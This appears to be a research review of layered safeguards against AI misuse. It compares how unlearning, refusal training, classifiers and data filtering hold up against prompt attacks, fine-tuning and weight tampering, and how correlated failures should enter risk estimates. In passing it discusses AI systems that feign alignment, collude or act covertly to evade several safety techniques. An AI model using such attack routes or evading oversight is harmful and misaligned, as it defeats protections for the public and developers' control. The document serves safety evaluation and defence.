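That pattern could also arise because the subject is hard to recognise. To find out, the developer can add the subject to the rules and retrain only the classifier. If the classifier starts to catch the requests while the unchanged layers still miss them, the missing rule was probably the cause. A guard model that reads its policy when it runs would allow a quicker first check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that ordinary classifiers infer a policy from labelled examples and need retraining when it changes, whereas this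 model can apply any policy a developer writes. The developer could run the model twice on the same requests, once with the developer's own rules and once with the second team's, and examine the requests on which the verdicts differ.

Researchers could measure the effect more directly by treating medicine as the forbidden subject, as Rathi and Radford did, and omitting one branch of it from the rules for the filter, the refusals and the classifier. In a second system, they would omit a different branch from each layer's rules. If the first system answers far more questions about its missing branch than the second does about any of its three, sharing the definition caused the difference. If both systems withhold answers about equally well, the safeguards generalise beyond their rules, and sharing is less dangerous than the arithmetic suggests.

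## Which attacks each safeguard resists that the others do not

If a shared hazard definition omits a subject, requests about it can get past every safeguard. Most other attacks defeat some safeguards but not others, so a developer adding a layer should look for one that stops attacks the existing layers miss. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of how safeguards hold up against different attacks, using 11 attacks on models with unlearning and on models with refusal training.

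### Eleven attacks on eight unlearning methods

The team used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from one open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions from each training run and added a model that TAR's developers had published, for a total of 65. Five attacks changed only the prompt, by adding text from an automated search, another language model or the researchers. Of the other six, two disturbed the model's activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text or biology papers.

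Unlearning can lower a model's WMDP score just by ruining the model, so the researchers also measured general ability. They combined the two in one score:

unlearning score = [(W₀ − W₁) − (U₀ − U₁)] / (W₀ − 25%)

W₀ and W₁ are the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after unlearning. U₀ and U₁ are its weighted average score on three general tests before and after, with half the weight on a test of conversation. A model that does no better than guessing on WMDP after unlearning and loses no general ability scores 1. Circuit breaking lowered W from 70% to 26% and U by about one point, so it scores (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96.

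The table shows the best version from each method, with WMDP accuracy before any attack and after the most effective attack of each kind.

| Method | What the training does | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Moves activations on hazardous text to right angles with the old ones | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | Makes the model imitate one that does not know the subject | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
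| PB&J | Alters activations to hurt performance on the hazardous subject | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| RMU | Pushes activations on hazardous text towards noise | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | Makes those activations resemble random noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| RMU with simulated attacks | Adds attacks on the activations during RMU | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | Worsens prediction of hazardous text and protects the rest | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
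| TAR | Simulates fine-tuning attacks during training | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

Prompt attacks had little effect. The best one raised ELM's accuracy by 14 points and that of the other methods by eight or less. Tampering restored accuracy to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods, close to the original model's 70%. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have judged circuit breaking almost perfect. TAR resisted tampering best, but the model it produced scored only 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original.

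Fine-tuning also worked quickly. The paper says all its fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, or updates to the weights, although its appendix lists some runs of 25 and 50. A single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. As in Łucki's experiment with ten unrelated examples, most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

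### How far one attack predicts another

Models that resisted one prompt attack usually resisted the others. Across the 65 models, the correlations between the gains from different prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. Five such tests therefore provide much less evidence than they seem to. If n tests all have the same correlation r with each other, they are worth

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

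At the lowest of those correlations, 0.78, five tests are equivalent to about 1.2 independent tests. A developer who reports that a model withstood five kinds of adversarial prompt therefore has little more evidence than one independent test would provide.

Tampering attacks correlated less strongly, both with each other and with prompt attacks. Still, on 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompt attack on 60 models, when the UK AI Security Institute tried one that most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might extract, even for a model whose weights stay private. The estimate did not generalize well to a different biology test from the Institute.

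Che and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that can reproduce most of the variation in a large table. Three scores reproduced 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked on the 65 models, and 96% for nine models from a separate test of refusals. They take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

Those percentages probably make the pattern look simpler than it is. The 65 models come from only a few training runs on one base model. Fine-tuning changed accuracy far more than prompts did, and the paper does not mention rescaling the attacks to give them equal weight, so the 89% may mostly reflect fine-tuning. A few scores can reproduce most of the variation in almost any table that covers nine models.

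Even so, a small number of shared factors would be a problem for a developer who stacks similar methods. Circuit breaking and ELM both resist prompts well but not fine-tuning, so the same short fine-tuning attack might break both. Either would be better combined with a safeguard that withstands fine-tuning, even if that safeguard does worse against prompts. Shared factors would reduce the testing needed, though, because one strong attack for each factor could replace many similar ones.

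These factors describe differences between models, not between requests, so they do not give ρ. Che and colleagues also did not test filtered models or outside classifiers, which may have quite different weaknesses.

### Refusals under tampering

Every refusal-trained model in Che's study failed against at least some attacks, especially fine-tuning and a commercial attack that spreads its prompts over several turns. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *TamperBench*, using nine tampering attacks on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was. To exclude attacks that had merely broken a model, they counted only those that lowered its score on a general exam by no more than a tenth.

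Every model scored above 0.74 after its worst attack. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, though by less. None of the defences the team added withstood the full set of attacks. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggested that size gives no protection. TAR reduced the worst score for one Llama model by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% on the general exam, compared with 45% for the undefended version.

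### The safeguards side by side

In the next table, "fails" means an attack usually gets past the safeguard or recovers most of what it withheld. "Partly" means the result depends on the model, the method or the attacker's effort. The last row covers an attacker who has the weights and uses whichever attack works best.

| Attack | Durable removal | Shallow unlearning | Refusal training | Classifiers |
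|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft wording | Untested | Untested | Fails: Karne | Partly, mainly after retraining: Karne |
| Encoding or language | Untested | Partly: Xiang and colleagues, Che and colleagues | Partly: Neuwinger and colleagues | Partly: *Unlocking LLM Safeguards* |
| Decomposition | Untested | Untested | Fails: Kothamasu and colleagues | Partly, if they read many exchanges together: Brown and colleagues |
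| Supplied information | Fails: O'Brien and colleagues | Resists, for circuit breaking: O'Brien and colleagues | Partly: earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues cite | Partly: *Relevance as a Vulnerability* |
| Benign fine-tuning | Resists: O'Brien and colleagues | Fails: Łucki and colleagues, Che and colleagues | Partly: Qi and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues | Resists by design if separate from the model; probes untested |
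| Adversarial fine-tuning | Partly: O'Brien and colleagues, *DETER* | Fails: Che and colleagues, Rosati and colleagues | Fails: Hossain and colleagues | Untested on the tuned model's answers |
| Removal of activation directions | Partly, in the nearest test: O'Brien and colleagues | Fails for RMU, partly for NPO: Łucki and colleagues | Fails: Łucki and colleagues | Fails, because the attacker runs the model without them |
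| Possession of the weights | Partly: O'Brien and colleagues | Fails: Che and colleagues | Fails: Hossain and colleagues | Fails, because the holder need not run them |

Evidence is mixed on whether switching languages defeats shallow unlearning. Che and colleagues found that translation consistently failed against their unlearned models, whereas Xiang's models still produced facts in Russian and Chinese after unlearning in English. Xiang's team had trained the models on the facts in those languages, but the hazardous biology in Che's model may have come mostly from English text, leaving less for a translated question to retrieve. There is much less evidence on encodings than on languages in every column.

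The evidence is also less independent than the number of names suggests, because Stephen Casper co-wrote the studies by Che, Hossain and O'Brien, which supply most of the entries on tampering.

### Durable removal after the other layers have gone

Durable knowledge removal is the only safeguard in the table that does not fail outright in any of the last four rows. An attacker who has undone the refusal training and runs the model without the classifiers still has to supply the missing facts.

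How much teaching this takes is uncertain. O'Brien's filtered models resisted training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. In *DETER*, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on data without medical documents needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. That amount equals about 0.0005% of the model's pretraining data, compared with about 0.05% for O'Brien's attack.

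The two studies used different criteria for recovered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions, while *DETER* measured how well a model predicted medical papers. A model can improve at that partly by learning how the papers are written, so *DETER* may overstate how many facts came back. *DETER* also used smaller models and covered a broader subject. Even so, the gap between the two results is too large for a developer to assume that a filter will last as long as O'Brien's did.

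*DETER* also tested two additions to a filter. Applying RMU afterwards raised the amount of fine-tuning text needed from about 100,000 tokens to 150,000. Training the model to get worse at medical text throughout pretraining raised it to about 2.1 million, some 20 times as much as with the filter alone. RMU, a shallow form of unlearning, therefore added little protection against fine-tuning, as expected if the same fine-tuning quickly undoes it. It can still be worth adding to protect against other attacks, such as those that supply the model with text.

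The first three rows contain no direct evidence on durable removal, because O'Brien and colleagues did not test it against soft wording, other languages or divided tasks. In theory it should withstand at least soft wording, but this is unconfirmed.

### Repairs and supplied text

A separate classifier is the easiest safeguard to change after release. Claude Fable 5 returned with a new classifier 19 days after Anthropic suspended it. An update within days seems feasible, especially for a guard that reads a written policy each time it runs, but the public record of the nine cases contains no example. A quick update can also be poor, since some of Karne's retrained guards flagged many more harmless requests.

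Developers can retrain refusals or repeat unlearning on a model they host, but they must then check that it still works properly. A gap in the pretraining data is harder to repair, because they may have to train the model again. Once the weights are public, developers cannot repair the copies people already have. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report on this point.

Classifiers can also block an answer that draws on a document the user supplied. Circuit breaking also blocked such answers in O'Brien's tests, until fine-tuning removed it. If the developer hosts the model, fine-tuning the model does not change the weights of a separate classifier, which can still check the document and the answer. No other safeguard in the table has both of these properties.

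That advantage is plausible but unproven. Llama Guard 3's output depended mostly on the request, even when it was also given a web page, and an attacker may fine-tune a model to answer in a form that classifiers cannot decode. A developer could measure how much protection remains by running O'Brien's combination of fine-tuning and supplied text on a hosted copy and giving the classifier the request, the document and the finished answer.

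### Whether refusal training adds anything

No row of the table shows refusal training working where every other safeguard fails. The best evidence that it adds protection comes from individual requests that Gemma refused and the guards missed. Karne's four text guards missed between 37% and 74% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused on all eight tries. Even when the wording was blunt, gpt-oss-safeguard missed about 146 of the 635 requests (23%) that Gemma always refused.

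However, a better guard would close much of this gap. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the same blunt requests. Karne's figures show that refusals can catch requests that a particular guard misses, but they do not establish whether refusals resist any kind of attack that guards in general do not.

A second hint comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed, who found that a prompt inclining the model to refuse stopped more of their rewritten requests than Llama Guard 3 did. The prompt was useless against their main attack, however, and adding a prompt is not the same as refusal training.

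Refusals might also benefit from context, because the model receives the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and tool results, while a separate guard may receive only the latest message. GPT-5 left about half of the smaller questions in Brown's decomposition test unanswered, although Llama Guard 3 could barely distinguish them from permitted ones. GPT-5's use of context may explain this result, but OpenAI's own classifiers may also have blocked some of the questions. A developer can also give a guard more context, which helped in Pramod's tests.

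A researcher could separate the effect of refusal training from that of context by giving the same conversations to a model and a guard, first with full context for both and then with only the latest message. If the model still refuses attacks that the guard misses when both have full context, its refusals add protection that access to context does not explain. None of the studies in the table makes this comparison.

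Refusal training gives modest protection that the other safeguards cannot easily provide when someone downloads an open model, runs it without a classifier and asks for help with fraud or harassment. Knowledge removal does little against requests that need no rare knowledge, so refusals are the main obstacle left. They stop only people who use the model as its developer released it. One of the nine models that Che and colleagues downloaded ready-made was a version of Llama that someone had already tuned to comply with any request.

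### Getting an answer and getting help

Even when a model answers a harmful request, the answer may be useless. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability the model could lose, the attack that maximised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score also cut its result on the general exam from 59% to 18%. Despite its high harmfulness score, the tampered model probably could not have helped anyone with a difficult task.

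A more capable model can also be more dangerous than one that refuses just as often. After tampering, chat-trained versions of Llama 3 refused about as often as versions without chat training, but they scored higher on harmfulness, apparently because they wrote better answers.

Common tests cover only part of this. WMDP does not measure refusals, and Hossain's harmfulness score might be high for a fluent answer full of wrong biology. A filtered model that does not refuse could therefore look safe on WMDP and unsafe on Hossain's score, and both results would be correct.

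The difference matters most for harms that depend on precise facts. O'Brien's team thinks filtering removes such facts more reliably than it removes a model's tendency to comply. A model that complies without the facts may confidently give a procedure that does not work. For an insult or a simple scam, compliance is usually enough.

An evaluator can ask open questions about a hazardous subject, record whether each answer gets through, and have experts grade each answer for accuracy and practical use. The evaluator should report blocked answers separately from useless ones, because a user who supplies the right document may make a useless answer useful without defeating any further safeguard.

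## Estimating the risk that remains behind several layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that in security "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A developer who has measured each safeguard still has to estimate how many harmful attempts will get past all of them. The usual shortcut is to multiply the miss rates, which works only if the layers fail independently.

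### Three kinds of attempt

As an invented example, suppose 90% of harmful attempts on a model are plain requests, 9% use a disguise such as soft wording or translation, and 1% involve tampering. The system has three layers, which are refusal training, classifiers and durable knowledge removal. Suppose also that these layers fail independently within each kind of attempt.

| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Refusals fail | Classifiers fail | Durable removal fails | All three fail |
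|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 2% | 2% | 30% | 0.012% |
| Disguised | 9% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Tampering | 1% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| All attempts | 100% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 30% | 0.99% |

Multiplying the three averages in the bottom row gives 0.073 × 0.073 × 0.3, or 0.16%. The correct figure is 0.99%, about six times as high. It comes from multiplying within each row, weighting each product by that row's share of attempts, and adding the results. Plain requests make up 90% of the attempts but only about 1% of the successes.

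As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the refusals and classifiers fail together only because the same kinds of attempt are hard for both to stop. Over the whole mix of attempts, ρ is about 0.4.

Shallow unlearning, like durable removal, fails on 30% of plain and disguised attempts, but it also fails on every tampering attempt. Replacing durable removal with shallow unlearning raises the layer's average failure rate only from 30% to 30.7%, so a developer who multiplied the averages would still get 0.16% and see no difference between the two systems. The correct figure rises to 1.69%, which means the second system lets through 70% more attacks.

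Both correct figures assume that attackers keep using the same mix of methods. If they all switch to the method that works best, they succeed 30% of the time against durable removal and 100% of the time without it. Attackers who can only write prompts would choose disguise and succeed 7.5% of the time against either system. In this example, durable removal therefore helps only if someone can tamper with the model.

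The flat 30% is a simplification. In O'Brien's experiments, fine-tuning combined with a supplied document defeated every defence, so the figure for a determined tamperer could be much higher.

### The beta factor

Engineers who work with pumps and sensors have the same problem. In 1975, K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor method, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, describe as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause disables all the similar components at once. β (beta) is the second group's share of the total. Leaving out the terms for how often engineers test the equipment, the chance that two similar layers both fail is roughly

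joint failure ≈ [(1 − β)p]² + βp

where p is the chance that either one fails when needed. If p is 1% and β is 10%, separate faults coincide 0.008% of the time and common causes disable both layers 0.1% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times what multiplying the two failure rates would give. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point: when barriers rarely fail separately, even a small common cause can account for most of their joint failures.

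Engineers can estimate β before seeing any joint failures. The international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions about things such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The answers give a β of 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen note that the scores seem a bit arbitrary.

Language-model safeguards can fall far outside that range. The overlap between the two judges in Yang's study corresponds to a β of about 46%. A developer who used 10% from the engineering standard would have expected both judges to miss about 1.9% of dangerous actions, but they both missed 5.2%.

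When inspectors find a deficiency in one component, analysts at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, raise their estimate of the probability that it will fail and also adjust the probability that similar components will fail from the same cause. By analogy, an AI developer that learns of a new way past one classifier should raise its estimated probability of failure for every safeguard trained on similar data until it has tested them.

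### Why a fixed share suits accidents better than attackers

Heat, vibration and careless maintenance can make two pumps fail, but they are not aimed at the weaknesses the pumps share. If conditions stay much the same, the proportion of failures from common causes should too, so past records are a reasonable guide to it.

An attacker can change that share at will. In the invented example, β for the refusals and classifiers is about 43% over the whole mix, which gives the correct result that 3.3% of attempts get past both. A developer who tested only plain requests would measure a β of zero. If every attacker tampered with the model, every attempt would get past both layers. β depends on what the attackers do as well as on the safeguards, so no single value fits all three situations.

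β can also change as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that errors become more correlated across pairs of models as their capability rises. It also describes a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the same missile-launch program and again found substantial common-mode failure. A figure measured on last year's guard and model may therefore be too low for this year's.

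The simple method is also limited because it assumes that a common cause disables every layer. In the example, tampering disables the refusals and classifiers but often leaves durable knowledge removal working.

Rausand and Lundteigen describe how engineers can model each known common cause separately, such as a blocked pipe that feeds two pressure sensors, and use β only for the causes they cannot identify. A language model developer would make separate calculations for soft wording, a missing subject in the hazard definition and possession of the weights. β would then be an allowance for shared weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and the developer should admit that it is largely a guess.

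### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine shared failures among alignment techniques. These techniques aim to stop AI systems from causing harm through their own behaviour, rather than to stop people from misusing them. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

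They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models begin to feign good behaviour early in training.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging a task is not much easier than doing it.
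- Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes, of seven | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Rewards answers that people rate highly | 5 | 0 |
| RLAIF | Uses an AI system's ratings, based on written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Trains a stronger model under a weaker supervisor | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Has two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
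| Representation engineering | Changes the activations linked to particular concepts | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Would explain and predict without pursuing goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | Has a person split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques need few extra resources and fit current training methods, but they share almost all of their failure modes. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair because the only failure mode they share is dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often choose a technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same situations as the others. Littlewood and colleagues made a similar argument about software.

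These entries are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The authors call the analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring. The summary table lists iterated amplification as not prone to feigned good behaviour or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both, which would raise its count from two to four.

Even a perfect table of this kind would not be enough to estimate ρ or β, because it shows which conditions threaten two techniques but not how likely those conditions are or how often each technique would fail under them. It is mainly useful for choosing which combinations to test. For instance, representation engineering includes circuit breaking, and the earlier tampering results show that one favourable row does not make a technique robust.

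### Attackers who create their own correlations

Some critics doubt that measuring correlation helps much against an intelligent attacker, who can make layers fail together even if they would rarely do so by chance. Suppose a classifier misses every request in one rare language, and a model never refuses requests framed as one kind of story. If each feature appears in 5% of harmful requests, and no request has both, tests will find no joint failures and ρ will be slightly negative. An attacker who knows both weaknesses can write that kind of story in the rare language, and the request will get past both layers every time unless combining the two features stops one of them from working.

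The critics conclude that one very strong layer may protect better than many weak ones, because a skilled enough attacker can defeat any number of weak layers with little extra effort. Experiments such as O'Brien's combined attack on filtering and circuit breaking support the objection. The attack designed for Alotaibi and Ahmed's six-layer stack also succeeded more often than their separate tests had predicted.

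Dung and Mai's analysis is open to the same objection. Two of their failure modes involve AI systems that deceive people or collude, and such a system might look for a way past several techniques at once.

Defenders of layering reply that the attacker still has to find an attack that defeats every layer, which takes time and creates chances for detection. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 10% chance of an account ban. An attacker who needs 20 failed attempts to find a way through has a 12% chance of avoiding a ban. A second layer that doubled the number of failures to 40 would cut this to about 1.5%, even if the final attack defeated both layers every time.

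This reply is convincing for a hosted service that notices failed attempts and makes new accounts hard to get. It does not hold against someone who has the weights and can practise in private. It also weakens once an attacker publishes a working method, because others can then use it without failing first. Correlation measurements still help estimate how well the safeguards work against ordinary misuse, but only an adaptive attack on the whole system can show how much the layers hinder a skilled attacker.

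### A safety case that counts time

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant with refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. Their central measurement is how long it takes to get past the safeguards, rather than the share of attempts that succeed.

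The developer pays a red team to attack the system and records how many harmful requests each member gets answered over time. The team attacks the refusals and classifiers together, so the result includes any correlation between them and the developer doesn't have to estimate ρ.

A second team tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the main team's search for weaknesses. The main team's accounts stay open, but the system notifies members when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. The second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. This method preserves the dependence between detection and bans, since an attack that the classifiers never detect triggers no bans and adds no time. It could still miss a correlation between skills, because attackers who are unusually good at evading classifiers may also be unusually good at getting new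 accounts.

The developer then estimates the annual harm:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) is the distribution of time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates the risk with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

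Safeguards lower the risk by delaying the attacker. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and someone with an unprotected model would ask for ten a day, finishing in ten days. If the red team's results suggest that getting past the safeguards would take another 20 days, the attacker would need 30 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after ten. The risk falls sharply if few attackers would persist for 30 days, and hardly at all if most would.

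Clymer and colleagues also simulate a complete common-mode failure, in which someone finds a method that defeats every safeguard at once. With their example settings, the risk rises above the acceptable limit only after three months, because each harmful project takes long to complete. A developer who repairs the system or restricts access within one month would therefore act in time. This approach avoids estimating how likely a joint failure is, which is probably the hardest number to obtain.

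The argument requires a hosted model and depends heavily on the threat. It covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt, and Clymer and colleagues say it would not work for harms that take only a few days. They describe the risk calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and the one-month response time is an arbitrary placeholder.

### How Anthropic's risk reports combine safeguards

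Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 considers eight ways someone might get sustained help from the company's models with known chemical and biological weapons. The public version redacts one of them. The others include using a published jailbreak, buying a private one, abusing a trusted user's exemption and stealing the weights. Anthropic argues that each is rare, difficult or unlikely, and judges the overall risk to be "very low but not negligible" without multiplying failure rates.

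This approach separates attackers by their access and method, as the three-class example does. It also assumes that refusals add little protection, since Anthropic says widely known jailbreaks get around most current models' refusals. Most of the protection against prompts therefore comes from the classifiers. But the weapons section doesn't give the rate at which refusals and classifiers fail together, or probabilities for most of the eight routes, so a reader cannot check how the routes' probabilities add up to "very low".

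Anthropic says that many jailbreaks exploit "overlapping weaknesses", so fixing the weakness behind a known jailbreak may also block others that nobody has found. This overlap helps the defender, but it would be a disadvantage if several safeguards also shared the same weaknesses. Anthropic's section does not discuss that possibility.

According to the report, Anthropic had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten, and by February it knew of none from the previous six months or more. Even a rate of one day in five would not mean that the safeguards stop four attackers in five, because a patient attacker could work only on the days when a jailbreak was available and finish in five times as long. The risk also depends on how quickly jailbreaks are fixed, and Anthropic admits that fixing the ones it found privately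 took longer than it had hoped.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report listed slower, more powerful classifiers that would look for jailbreaks after they had happened. By February 2026, the company had made this a lower priority because the results were rarely useful enough to act on. An estimate based on the 2025 list would therefore count a layer that no longer added much protection.

Anthropic later disclosed a larger gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 report said that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The public February report, published during that period, described two large groups with exemptions and put all others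 at a few hundred users. The classifiers' miss rate for the unfiltered traffic was 100%, whatever their score in tests, though this does not show that anyone misused the access.

The August report is more explicit about how it calculates another risk, harm from a model's own misaligned behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that it divides this risk into three classes and breaks each into factors:

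risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm × fraction not mitigated

As thezvi points out, this breakdown of the risk is true by definition and helps only if someone can estimate the factors. The factors also depend on each other. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that its safeguards would limit the harm from widespread misalignment that its tests had missed. thezvi doubts this, because whatever hid the problem from the tests would probably hide it from the other safeguards too. The last factor should therefore be the fraction of harm not mitigated given that the tests have failed, which could be much higher than the fraction without that condition.

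Anthropic acknowledges one such dependence in the August report. If its models turned out to be good at acting covertly, many of the report's other claims would fail too. The report gives no numerical estimate for this possible common-mode failure.

Outside review could help readers judge these arguments. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, but that review did not cover the weapons safeguards.

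### What an estimate should report

A single percentage for the whole system hides most of what a reader needs to check it. A useful estimate would include:

- **Access level:** separate results for people who can only write prompts, people who can fine-tune a hosted copy and people who have the weights. It should also list any users or traffic for which a safeguard is switched off.
- **Attack class:** the result for each kind of attack, the assumed share of attempts in each class, and the result if every attacker chose the most successful one.
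- **Conditional failure rates:** how often each layer misses the attempts that got past the layers before it. This matters because a guard may do worse on exactly the requests that the model answers, as Qwen3Guard did in Karne's test.
- **Tests of the whole stack:** the success rate of attackers who adapt to all the layers together, with the number of attempts and the time they had.
- **Response time:** how long the developer takes to notice and repair a joint failure, and how much harm an attacker could do in the meantime.

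Conditional rates make the calculation exact without any assumption of independence. Within one attack class, the chance that three layers all fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed)

Few attempts reach the last layer, so testing it on those that do takes many requests. If A and B each miss 2% of plain requests independently, an evaluator would need 250,000 requests to get about 100 that reach C. The evaluator could instead switch off A and B and test C alone, but would have to assume that C does as well on the requests A and B miss as on the rest.

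Tests of the whole stack have a similar problem. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. All 300 attempts against Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack on Llama-2 failed, but they were three runs on the same 100 behaviours, so the uncertainty is larger. Showing that the rate is no higher than the 0.16% in the invented example would take nearly 1,900 independent attempts without a success.

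Automation could make such numbers easier to obtain. In an update dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic announced an automated red-teaming system. It had compared the system with its bug bounties on the same eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. A developer could run such a system after every change to a model or guard, though testing on eight questions would provide little evidence about subjects that the hazard definition leaves out.
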